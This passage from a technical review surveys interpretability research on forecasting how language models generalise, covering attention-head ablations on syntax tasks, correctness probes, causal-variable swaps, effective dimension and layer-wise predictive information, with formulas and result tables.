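Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) found on the same task, in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, that one model can also contain both rules. They took a partly trained model with an OOD accuracy of 30% and switched off some of its heads without changing any weights. Switching off one set of heads left a network with 100% OOD accuracy, while switching off another left one that scored 0% on OOD sentences and 100% on ID ones, as the linear rule would. They could still find both kinds of network later in training, even as the full model moved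 towards the hierarchical rule. When they added 10,000 examples that contradicted the linear rule to the 100,000 in the training data, they could no longer find a network that followed the linear rule.

This supports the idea that a circuit can persist as long as no training data contradicts it. But the method can't predict behaviour in advance, because choosing the heads required out-of-distribution examples.

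### When removing a predictive head helps

Hierarchical heads might predict nesting because the model uses them to check it. To test this, Li and colleagues made every head in a model spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. This ablation lowered OOD accuracy in models with violation-detecting heads on OOD strings, as expected, but raised it in models with sign-matching heads on OOD strings. Sign-matching heads were interfering with the rule, even though they predicted nesting about as well as violation-detecting heads did. Li and colleagues found similar results when they ablated one head at a time or replaced each head's attention with its average pattern.

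The reversal depends on how the heads are sorted. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ID strings consistently favoured violations on OOD strings. When Li and colleagues sorted the heads by their behaviour on ID strings, ablating either type tended to lower OOD accuracy. The reversal therefore applies to heads sorted by their OOD behaviour, which a real forecast could not use.

It is unclear why models that check nesting would also have heads that interfere with it. Sign-matching heads are probably not leftovers, because weight decay made them more common. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be side effects of learning to check nesting, or that they may work on familiar strings but malfunction on unfamiliar ones.

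The same ablation reduced ID accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of just 0.24. This may be because models have backup circuits that compensate for the ablation on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. If so, finding that an ablation has no effect on ID data is weak evidence that the ablated component is unimportant on OOD data. The same caution applies to the BERT experiments in which deleting phrase boundaries hardly affected word predictions.

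In the question models, ablating the heads that predicted the rule changed average OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point and left ID accuracy perfect, so these heads had no noticeable effect on the rule.

Other attention patterns are essential to a model's behaviour. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models to complete strings with 20 or more types of bracket. To choose the right closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket still open, and the head in the second layer put almost all its attention there. Blocking that attention link lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about 1 point. A probe could decode the nesting depth from the hidden states, but deleting that information had almost no effect.

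Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast with Li and colleagues' results. A single earlier token determines which bracket to close, whereas judging a whole string requires information from many tokens.

### Prediction without a known mechanism

Li and colleagues argue that researchers should also judge an interpretation by how well it predicts behaviour on unseen inputs, whether or not it identifies a cause. The results of causal experiments often fit several explanations, and explanations found in one setting frequently fail in another. Even an imperfect prediction could be useful if it warned developers that a model might behave badly in unusual cases.

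But without a known mechanism, there is little reason to expect a predictive pattern to carry over to a different kind of model or task. For the question models, researchers had to write a new definition of a predictive head and check it on models whose OOD behaviour they could measure. Huang and colleagues found that the most robust features for predicting whether single answers are correct were those with a distinctive causal role.

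### What pushes models towards the hierarchical rule

Attention patterns may show which rule a model has learned, but not why it learned that rule. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin and colleagues attribute this largely to the training data. They trained models both to copy statements and to form questions. The training questions all fit both rules, but the copied statements could include centre embedding, where a clause separates a subject from its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Without such statements, none of the 50 random seeds produced a model that learned the hierarchical rule for questions. When all the copied statements had centre embedding, the models strongly favoured that rule. To predict the next word in these sentences, a model has to track which subject belongs to which verb, and a hierarchical structure makes this easier.

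Mixing the two kinds of statement made the outcome harder to predict. Qin and colleagues measured OOD accuracy every 2,000 training steps and calculated the average change between checkpoints:

TV = (1/|T|) Σₜ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|

Here T is the set of checkpoints. Runs with low total variation (TV) ended at either 0% or 100%, whatever the mixture. More mixed data led to more unstable runs, and even stable runs could settle on different rules.

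The variety of sentence structures also mattered. With fewer than 5 structures among the centre-embedded statements, the models memorised the statements and did not apply the rule to new ones. With 5 to 20, OOD accuracy kept rising and falling. With 50 or more, the models reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. Data composition therefore helps to predict how often models will learn each rule, but not which rule a model trained from a particular seed will learn.

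The training objective also affects which rule a model learns. Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives and found that only next-token prediction over the whole sequence consistently led to the hierarchical rule. Models trained only on the output, such as the finished question, often did not learn it. They suggest that a hierarchical grammar is the simpler description of whole sentences, even if the linear rule is simpler for choosing one auxiliary. In one dataset where a linear grammar gave the better balance of simplicity and fit, the models did not learn the hierarchical rule. Their explanation is close to the compression argument that Marty and colleagues tested on images.

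A measure of how tree-like a model's computation is can help to choose between architectures. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, start from the idea that in a strictly hierarchical computation, the representation of "red apples" does not depend on the rest of the sentence. For each phrase p, they compare v_p, the sum of its words' final hidden states, with ṽ_p, the same sum when the model can't attend to words outside the phrase in its upper layers. A tree T divides a sentence into nested phrases, and its total dependence on context is:

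C(T) = Σ_p d(v_p, ṽ_p)

The distance d is small when the two vectors point in similar directions. The tree score is the average of C(T) over random trees minus C(T) for the best tree found, averaged over sentences. The score is high if some way of nesting the phrases makes them much less dependent on context than a random nesting does.

On two datasets, the score correlated more strongly with success on new combinations of familiar words and phrases than in-distribution accuracy did. On a third, in-distribution accuracy predicted that success perfectly. The correlations came from many checkpoints of five runs per dataset, so they partly reflect changes during training rather than differences between finished models.

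*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) applied the tree score to models with different numbers of layers. Earlier studies had stopped training when ID accuracy levelled off, and reported OOD accuracies below 20%. With much longer training, average OOD accuracy across seeds reached 80%. Models of intermediate depth learned the hierarchical rule most often, and very shallow or very deep ones rarely did. In both English tasks, the tree score on training sentences was highest at the best depth, whereas weight size and attention concentration did not identify that depth. However, the published comparison covers only three depths per task and does not test whether the score can distinguish between seeds at the same depth.

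The data has a weaker effect in natural text than in these artificial languages. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models first on Wikipedia text, then on English text without the sentences that clearly favour the hierarchical rule for matching verbs to subjects. When the first stage was also in English, including such sentences in that stage raised accuracy on the main test from 56.0% to 61.5% (guessing would score 50%). The gain was only 1.7 points when the first stage was in German, 1.0 in Russian and 0.5 in Japanese. Transfer also failed between two stages of English when the same words had different token numbers in each.

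### Larger models

Li and colleagues knew in advance which rules their models might learn, which is rarely possible with a large language model. They also expect individual heads to have less distinct roles in larger models, which would make a test based on a single head less informative.

Even in moderately small models, it can be difficult to find the same attention head in two training runs. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, retrained GPT-style models of up to 124 million weights with different seeds and matched each head to the most similar one in the same layer of another run. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.7 in the fifth. Deeper models varied more in their middle layers, and weight decay made the heads more consistent. Predicting a model's rule from its heads requires some variation,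 since identical heads couldn't be used to distinguish models that learned different rules. But if a head has no clear counterpart in another run, a test designed around it may not apply to that run.

Reading the internals of large models has not yet reliably improved forecasts of their behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's hidden states did no better than agents that saw only the transcript.

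## Predicting whether a single answer will be correct

Li and colleagues needed many trained models to show which attention patterns go with which rule. Someone who uses one finished model usually wants to know only whether its answer to a particular input is right. A forecaster can learn from familiar inputs on which the model's successes and failures are known. It is harder to predict success on new kinds of input, for which there are no such labels.

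Each method gives an input x a score f(x), which should be higher when the model's answer is right. AUC-ROC then measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The simplest score is output confidence, the average log-probability that the model gave to the n tokens of its answer:

f(x) = (1/n) Σₜ log p(token t)

A model's confidence can help predict whether its answer is correct without labelled examples, but a model can be confidently wrong. A correctness probe is trained on the model's right and wrong answers to familiar inputs, and predicts from a hidden state h whether a new answer is right. A third approach starts from a known method of solving the task and checks whether the model has computed a causal variable, which is an intermediate result that the method requires.

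### Probes read before the answer begins

A model's hidden states at the end of the prompt already contain some information about whether it will succeed. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on these states to predict success in mathematics and programming. A model succeeded on a mathematics problem if the most common of its five answers was right. The table gives the probes' AUC-ROC for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that can reason with low, medium or high effort.

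| Test set | Problems | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| AMC (school contests) | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |
| GSM8K (simple word problems) | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 (a harder contest) | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |

Averaged over MATH, GSM8K and AIME, the score fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict from the prompt. But most of the fall comes from AIME, where the model got only two problems wrong at high effort. A non-linear probe averaged 0.76 and so seemed to recover much of the loss, but this also depends on those two problems. The AMC results support the conclusion better, although on MATH the probe did equally well at every level of effort.

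A problem's wording is also a good predictor of its difficulty. On MATH, a classifier that used only the problem's words scored 0.77 to 0.78. On programming problems, where one working attempt out of five counted as success, the hidden-state probe scored 0.91 for the small coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 0.67 to 0.71 for GPT-OSS-20B.

The AMC problems have difficulty scores calculated from students' results. Probes predicted these scores with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the share of a model's attempts that would succeed with correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64. Some of this gap may be noise, because GPT-OSS-20B made only five attempts per problem. Probes trained on the model's own successes still predicted its failures better than the human scores did. Difficulty for humans and difficulty for the model also diverged as effort increased. GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer reasoning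 on problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

One use for these probes is routing, which means choosing a model for each problem to balance expected success against cost. Lugoloobi and colleagues' router picks the model i with the highest value of:

p̂ᵢ(x) − λcᵢ

Here p̂ᵢ(x) is the probe's estimate of the chance that model i will succeed, cᵢ is the model's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. With λ = 0.2, a free model with an 80% chance of success scores 0.80, and the most expensive model scores 0.75 if its chance is 95%, so the router picks the free one.

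On MATH, routing among five options got 91.7% of the problems right for $10.35. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that this saved about 70% compared with GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, which got 92.0% right for $40.00. But the same model at medium effort got 91.4% right for $11.78, so routing saved only 12% compared with that setting. On GSM8K, routing was at most 0.1 percentage points more accurate than always using the inexpensive Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it cost more.

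### Error probes on unfamiliar questions

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested how well correctness probes transfer between kinds of question, using four models with 7 or 8 billion weights and ten datasets that ranged from trivia to arithmetic and film reviews. Their probes could also read hidden states from the answer, and worked best at the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, a probe scored 0.85 there, 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.71 at the last token of the response. The best confidence score reached 0.75.

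When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, it usually scored above 0.5 but rarely predicted correctness better than the model's confidence did. The test was lenient because they counted a score of 0.3 as 0.7, in case the relation had reversed, and chose the layer and token that worked best on the test dataset. Transfer was best between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They conclude that models have several signals of correctness, each tied to a skill, rather than one universal signal.

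Some errors are much harder to detect than others. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to recognise the pattern of answers. The probes scored 0.84 to 0.90 at identifying questions that drew many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 at identifying questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. A probe would be most useful for these consistent errors, because asking a question several times already reveals when the answers vary.

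A probe could also choose the right answer from the 30 samples when the model usually gave a wrong one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points for some types of error. The hidden states therefore contained information about which answer was right, but the model did not use it when answering.

Lugoloobi and colleagues found that probes transferred unevenly even within mathematics. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.79 on MATH, close to the 0.85 scored by a probe trained on MATH. For GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort, the corresponding scores were 0.54 and 0.85.

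Training probes on more varied data can help them generalise. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. Probes trained on those datasets found a signal in the hidden states that the first probes had missed. Training on several datasets raised scores on a left-out dataset by 0.23 to 0.42 for Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3B. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying scored about 0.28 on more ordinary kinds of truth and falsehood, worse than guessing. A probe trained on every kind did well on all of them, but that does not show how it would do on a kind it had never seen.

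In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) suspected that probes rely on clues such as answer length. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained a probe to predict whether that word was accurate. They paired both right and wrong answers with each word equally often, so neither the answer's length nor the added word was enough to predict this by itself. For Gemma-2-2B, this probe scored 0.76 on new questions from the trivia dataset it was trained on, 0.74 on a second dataset and 0.65 on a third, which covers obscure topics. An ordinary probe scored 0.77, 0.65 and 0.54 on the same three tests.

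The new labels improved transfer in five of six comparisons across three small models. But the two kinds of probe also use different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. All three datasets consist of factual questions, for which Orgad and colleagues had already found some transfer. The main comparisons do not include output confidence.

Transfer may also depend on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes for a Llama model did better than always predicting the more common outcome, by 18.9 percentage points on familiar datasets and 15.2 on unfamiliar ones. Probes for a Gemma model and a Qwen model did worse on average than this baseline on unfamiliar datasets.

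### Locating a causal variable

A correctness probe can rely on any feature that separates right answers from wrong ones in familiar data, even if the model does not use that feature to produce the answer. Huang and colleagues therefore based their predictions on variables they could show affect the answer.

In one of their tasks, the model is given "Anna and Ben were working at the school. Ben decided to give a book to" and should answer "Anna", the name that occurs only once. Earlier research had suggested that language models first work out whether the unrepeated name came first or second, then output the name in that position. The position is the causal variable V.

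To find where the model stores V, Huang and colleagues run it on two inputs, a base and a source. They replace part of the base's hidden state with the same part of the source's:

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

The rows of Q are vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. Multiplying a vector by QᵀQ keeps the part along these rows, and multiplying it by I − QᵀQ keeps the rest. For example, if r_base is (3, 1), r_source is (−2, 5) and Q has the single row (0, 1), the new hidden state is (3, 5).

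Suppose the base is the sentence about Anna and Ben, and the source is "Clara and David were working at the school. Clara decided to give a book to". The unrepeated name comes first in the base and second in the source. If the replaced part contains only this position, the model should answer "Ben", the second name in the base. An answer of "David" would mean that the replaced part also contained the name.

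A method called Distributed Alignment Search adjusts Q to make the expected answers as likely as possible. It minimises this loss over many pairs:

loss = mean of −log p(expected answer after the swap)

To locate a variable, Huang and colleagues searched over layers and tokens, using 10,000 pairs of inputs that the model had answered correctly. They measured how well they had located it by the share of swaps that produced the expected answer. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they located the position in a 256-dimensional part of the hidden states in layers 9 to 12, at the second mention of the repeated name.

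### From a causal variable to a prediction

The first of their two methods, counterfactual simulation, tests whether V works normally on an unfamiliar input. Suppose the names are now those of Chinese poets, as in "Li Bai and Du Fu were working at the school. Li Bai decided to give a book to", and the model answers "Du Fu". This is the second name, so V should have the value "second". Huang and colleagues copy V's part of the hidden state into the model's runs on k familiar sentences and count how often it then answers with the second name there:

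f(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ 1[answer after swap i = expected answer i]

The term in brackets is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If the model gives the second name in 9 of 10 familiar sentences, the score is 0.9, so "Du Fu" is probably right. If it does so in only 5, the score is 0.5, and "Du Fu" is less likely to be right because the model may have reached it in some other way. A second version of the score uses the probabilities of the expected answer's first tokens instead of counting matches.

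The other method, value probing, is cheaper. A linear classifier τ learns from familiar inputs to read the value of V from the hidden state. The score is the highest probability it gives to any value:

f(x) = maxᵢ τ(h)ᵢ

If τ gives "second" a probability of 0.95 and "first" 0.05, the score is 0.95. If it gives them 0.55 and 0.45, the score is 0.55, because the hidden state does not clearly match either familiar value. A correctness probe needs examples of wrong answers, which can be rare and hard to collect, but neither of these methods does.

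### Ten changes to the input

Huang and colleagues tested the methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five tasks, each with two changes that left the correct method of solving it the same:

| Task | Causal variable | Changes to the input |
|---|---|---|
| Track names | Position of the unrepeated name | Chinese names; reworded prompt |
| Judge whether a price is in a range | Whether it meets each of the two limits | Different currency sign; typos |
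| Name a city's country | The country | Different language; examples from one country only |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Position of the chosen option | Different option labels; a misleading extra option |
| Refuse questions about Harry Potter | Whether to refuse | Longer passages; reworded prompt |

The changes lowered the model's accuracy by between 1 and 27 percentage points. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Counterfactual simulation had the highest AUC-ROC for eight of the ten changes, and its average was 13.84% above earlier methods. Results for seven of the changes show how much the advantage varied:

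| Change | Output confidence | Correctness probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Different currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| City task in a different language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Example cities from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Longer Harry Potter passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
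| Reworded Harry Potter prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

The confidence column shows the best of several versions for each change. This slightly favours confidence, because a forecaster would not know in advance which version to use. The correctness probe reads the last token of the prompt.

Scores on familiar inputs did not predict which methods were more robust. In the price task, the correctness probe scored 0.955 on familiar prompts and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. When the currency sign changed, the probe fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation only to 0.856. Part of counterfactual simulation's advantage comes from knowing where the model represents the causal variable. With Chinese names, a correctness probe scored 0.806 when it read that variable and 0.607 when it read the last token of the prompt. Value probing was less reliable, scoring only 0.611 on the same change.

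Confidence predicted correctness well when the change hardly affected the model. In the city task, the prompt began with two example cities and their country. When both cities were in Vietnam, accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and confidence (0.933) was as good a predictor as counterfactual simulation (0.932). When both were in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the score for confidence fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.931.

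Counterfactual simulation requires knowing at least partly how the model solves the task. For names and prices, anyone who knows the full algorithm can compute the right answer and compare it with the model's, so these tasks are more useful for testing the method than for applying it. The city and exam questions are closer to real use, because knowing that the model looks up a country or picks an option does not reveal which country or option is right. But on the exam questions with a misleading option, the method was only slightly better than confidence.

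The method also takes a lot of computation. If an answer has n tokens and the test uses k familiar inputs, it takes about n × k forward passes, each running the whole model to produce one token. Measuring confidence takes only n passes. In the price task, Huang and colleagues examined 98 tokens of each answer, so ten familiar inputs would mean about 980 passes for one prediction. They did not run the method on a 70-billion-weight model because of the computation required.

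### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

A model can also give a right answer by a method that fails when the question changes slightly. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition to predict when this will happen. The competition uses problems and models from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), an annual contest for AI systems. Each entry receives a problem, a model that solved it and a type of change, such as new numbers, and must predict whether the model will fail on most of the changed versions.

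Mathematicians write the solution to each problem as a short program that can compute the right answers for new versions of the problem. The plan was to use 150 problems for training and 30 secret ones for testing. With at least eight models, this gives about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. Entries may use hidden states, weights and token probabilities, so a winning method would not have to rely on a model's internals.

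Initial tests on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model suggest that the task is difficult. A probe on the last input token reached at most 58.4% accuracy, and a classifier based on the model's confidence during its reasoning reached at most 69.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The results varied by about 7.5 and 10 points respectively, so it is unclear which method is better. According to its website, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* was scheduled to open in July 2026 and end with a workshop on 11 December. No results appear to be public as of early December.

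### Does a predictor have to be causal?

Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour on new inputs. Li and colleagues disagree, arguing that causal experiments can be misleading about which structures are predictive. In their models, some attention heads predicted the nesting rule even though ablation suggested that the heads interfered with it. They also point to genetics, where correlations have linked traits such as red hair and tolerance of painkillers, and where editing a single gene can disrupt unrelated processes.

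However, the two studies predict different things and test causes differently:

| | Huang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they predict | Whether one answer is right | Which rule a model follows |
| What varies between cases | The input | The model |
| Causal test | Replace a variable's value with one from another input | Spread a head's attention evenly |
| Sign of a causal role | The answer changes as the algorithm predicts | Accuracy on unfamiliar inputs falls |

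A side effect of training can be enough to tell models apart. If training runs that lead to the nesting rule also tend to produce a certain kind of head, that head helps identify the rule whether or not the model uses it. But Huang and colleagues need a signal that stays connected to the right answer within one model as the inputs change. A side effect may lose that connection, which could explain why the correctness probe did so much worse with a different currency sign.

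The causal test that replaces a variable's value shows what that part of the hidden state represents, because the new answer depends on the value inserted. The test that spreads a head's attention evenly shows what happens without the head's usual attention pattern, but not what information the head had been passing on.

Huang and colleagues' results show that a causal role does not guarantee good predictions. Some hidden states in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly on unfamiliar inputs, probably because the model computes them successfully whether or not its final answer is right. Predictions were generally better when the variable had been located more accurately, but this relation disappeared once nearly all the swaps produced the expected answer.

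The heads that predicted the nesting rule while interfering with it are evidence against requiring features to have a causal role when comparing models, although they come from very small networks. Neither study tests whether causal variables distinguish models better than other features do. Such a test would require finding the same variable in many models that had learned different rules.

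## Dimension, similarity and weight spectra as predictors

Counterfactual simulation requires a known method of solving the task, and the attention test for parentheses required a list of rules that the models might have learned. Researchers rarely have either for a large language model. Some have therefore looked for a single number, computed from a model's hidden states or weights, that would rank models by how well they generalise, whatever rule they follow.

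### Effective dimension

A hidden state may contain thousands of numbers, yet the hidden states for different texts may differ mainly along a few directions. Effective dimension estimates how many. The researcher runs M texts through the model, takes the hidden state of each text's last token and subtracts the average. If these vectors are the rows of a matrix F, their covariance matrix is:

C = FᵀF / M

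The eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of C are the variances of the hidden states along a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their sum gives its share of the total variance, pᵢ, and then:

effective dimension = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The eigenvalues 8, 1 and 1 have shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The sum in the exponent is 0.639, so the effective dimension is about 1.89.

| Eigenvalues | Shares of the variance | Effective dimension |
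|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.89 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 2.45 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3.00 |

Effective dimension depends only on how evenly the variance is spread across directions, not on what those directions represent. Two models could have the same effective dimension and encode quite different things, so only experiments can show whether it is related to generalisation.

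### How it changes during training

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured effective dimension at many points in the pretraining of OLMo-2 and Pythia, two families of open models. While the loss fell almost steadily, effective dimension dropped sharply in a short first phase, when the models produced repetitive text, then rose two- to threefold, then fell again. In the largest OLMo-2 model they followed, which has 7 billion weights, effective dimension later rose and fell once more.

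The Pythia models learned short phrases during the long rise in effective dimension. Li, Agrawal and colleagues compared each model's probabilities with those of a simple phrase counter, which finds the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in the training data and counts what came next. On trivia questions, these runs were at most five tokens long in 89% of cases. Agreement between the model and the counter peaked late in the rise, then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on the trivia questions improved mostly while effective dimension was falling after the rise, whereas accuracy on multiple-choice science questions improved in both phases. A high effective dimension is therefore not in itself a good or bad sign.

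One possible explanation comes from a simplified model, which reproduced the three phases only when some tokens were much more frequent than others and the hidden states had fewer dimensions than there were tokens. Both conditions hold in ordinary language models. The simplified model first separated the frequent tokens, and later had to fit the rare ones into directions already in use.

Later training stages also changed effective dimension. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, it rose during fine-tuning on example answers and during preference training, then fell during reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. After that last stage, the model solved more problems from a school mathematics contest with 16 attempts at each, but fewer with 256. This suggests its answers had become less varied.

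Li, Agrawal and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational. One of their tests shows that a direction's variance is a poor guide to its importance. Removing the ten directions with the most variance from the 7-billion-weight model's hidden states hardly changed its accuracy on the science questions (97.0% to 96.6%), while keeping only those ten reduced it to 15.5%.

### A forecast that worked for images

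The best evidence that such a number can forecast OOD accuracy comes from image classifiers, not language models. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, used a different kind of effective dimension, which depends on the task. The hidden states of all images in one class form a cloud. If a network's hidden states are projected onto randomly chosen directions, the clouds of different classes eventually overlap when there are too few directions. The critical number N is the smallest number of directions at which a flat boundary still separates the clouds at least half the time:

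N = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²))

Here P is the number of clouds, D their effective dimension and R their effective radius. The utility Ψ lies between 0 and 1, and is low when the network has compressed the clouds more than separating them requires. Other things being equal, halving D halves N, so a low D makes the familiar classes easier to separate. But Chou and colleagues found that a low D predicted worse results on unfamiliar classes.

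Chou and colleagues trained several types of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and varied the learning rate, weight decay and random seed. All the networks classified more than 99% of the training images and 88% to 95% of the test images correctly. They then trained a linear probe on each network to recognise classes that the network had never seen. Accuracy on these new classes varied widely, and CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted it poorly. D and Ψ, measured only on CIFAR-10, predicted it well across network types. Networks with low D and Ψ did worse on the new classes, perhaps because they had kept only the few features that the original ten classes required.

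The next test used published networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Each of 20 designs had an older and a newer set of weights, and the newer set was always more accurate on ImageNet. When D and Ψ were both higher for one set, Chou and colleagues predicted that that set would do better on nine other image datasets. They were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), whereas choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only about a third of the time.

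That comparison makes the measures look better than they are, because they favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 designs in the published table. Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, though nobody could have known to do this without testing the weights on the new datasets. The newer weights did better on most of the datasets for three designs, and the measures identified only one of these. The other two were vision transformers, for which the predictions were right on only one and four of the nine datasets.

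The method is less useful for corrupted versions of familiar images, such as blocky or noisy ones, where ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. Untrained networks have a high D and generalise badly, so the measure is useful only for comparing trained networks of similar accuracy. Chou and colleagues leave extending it to language as an open problem.

### Similarities between languages

Some evidence for language models comes from transfer between human languages. Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin (2026), in *Similarity All The Way Up*, asked whether models that represent related languages similarly are better at applying what they learn in one language to another.

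They ran 7,500 sentences in each of 38 Indo-European languages through 12 models. For each language and layer, they computed how closely the hidden states pointed along a fixed set of random directions, which gave a distribution P. They measured the distance between two languages a and b with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), which is zero for identical distributions, and averaged it over the L layers:

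d(a, b) = (1/L) Σₗ JS(Pₗ(a), Pₗ(b))

A standard algorithm then built a tree by joining the closest languages into groups and those groups into larger ones. Rakshit and colleagues compared this tree with one that linguists had derived from related words for 170 concepts. Their main measure is the correlation between the heights at which pairs of languages join in the two trees. If Danish joins Norwegian low in both trees and joins Hindi only near the top, those pairs raise the correlation.

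Many of the groups matched. XLM-RoBERTa separated the Germanic, Romance and Indo-Aryan languages, and the models grouped Hindi with Urdu although the two languages use different scripts. There were also strange errors, such as several models pairing Greek with Welsh.

For eight of the models, Rakshit and colleagues compared the trees with accuracy on XNLI, which poses the same inference task as MNLI in many languages. The rank correlation was 0.81 for the main measure and 0.79 for another that compares the broad arrangement of the groups. A third measure, which requires small groups to match exactly, had a statistically insignificant correlation of 0.38. Grouping languages into the right large families therefore seems to matter more than placing each language with its closest relatives.

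The correlation was measured across only eight models, all from older families such as BERT and Pythia. Some were trained mainly on English and others on about a hundred languages. Multilingual training improved the match with the linguists' tree, and it should also improve accuracy on XNLI, so it could account for much of the correlation. A tree that resembles the linguists' tree is also not enough for good inference, because the Pythia models' trees began to resemble it after only 100 training steps. A stricter test would compare models trained on the same mixture of languages.

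### A peak before the last layer

A summary number can also vary within a model. In *The Generalization Ridge* (Chang, Deng and Chen, 2025), the number is predictive information, an estimate of how much a layer's hidden states reveal about the correct next token. The estimate uses two tables of similarities between inputs. An entry in G_Z is high when two inputs have similar hidden states at that layer, and an entry in G_Y is high when their correct next tokens have similar vectors. Predictive information is then:

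I(Z; Y) = H(G_Z) + H(G_Y) − H(G_Z ∘ G_Y)

The symbol ∘ means multiplying the tables entry by entry, and each table is scaled so its diagonal sums to one. H is the entropy of a table's eigenvalues, which also appears in the exponent of effective dimension.

In one experiment, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the 12-layer GPT-2 Small to continue number sequences that start again from zero after reaching a limit. With five possible numbers and steps of two, a sequence might run 1, 3, 0, 2, 4. Each number was paired with a random number that the model had to ignore. Training sequences used 13 possible numbers, and OOD sequences used other counts between 5 and 25. They made the model answer directly from each layer to find out what that layer could already predict.

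| Layer | Predictive information | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.042 | 0.2% | 5.1% |
| 8 | 0.188 | 0.2% | 35.4% |
| 9 | 0.230 | 1.5% | 40.3% |
| 10 | 0.272 | 53.4% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.248 | 79.2% | 52.7% |
| 12 | 0.019 | 93.2% | 50.0% |

OOD accuracy and predictive information both peaked at layer 10, while ID accuracy kept rising. Chang and colleagues conclude that the middle and upper-middle layers hold the information that generalises and that the last layers specialise in the training data. They found similar peaks in predictive information in other models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and on other tasks.

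Predictive information and OOD accuracy do not match closely, though. Layer 12 had less predictive information than layer 7 but about ten times its OOD accuracy. The estimate of predictive information may fall in the last layer partly because the hidden states there take a different form, even if they still determine the answer.

A second experiment supports the idea that the last layers are less useful on OOD data. Chang and colleagues kept a model's weights fixed and adjusted only how strongly each layer contributed. The last layers contributed less after adjustment on OOD data than after adjustment on ID data. The adjustment requires OOD examples, so it cannot be used to forecast generalisation. The peak can help a researcher choose a layer for a probe, but it has not been used to predict which of two models will generalise better.

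### Heavy-tailed weight spectra

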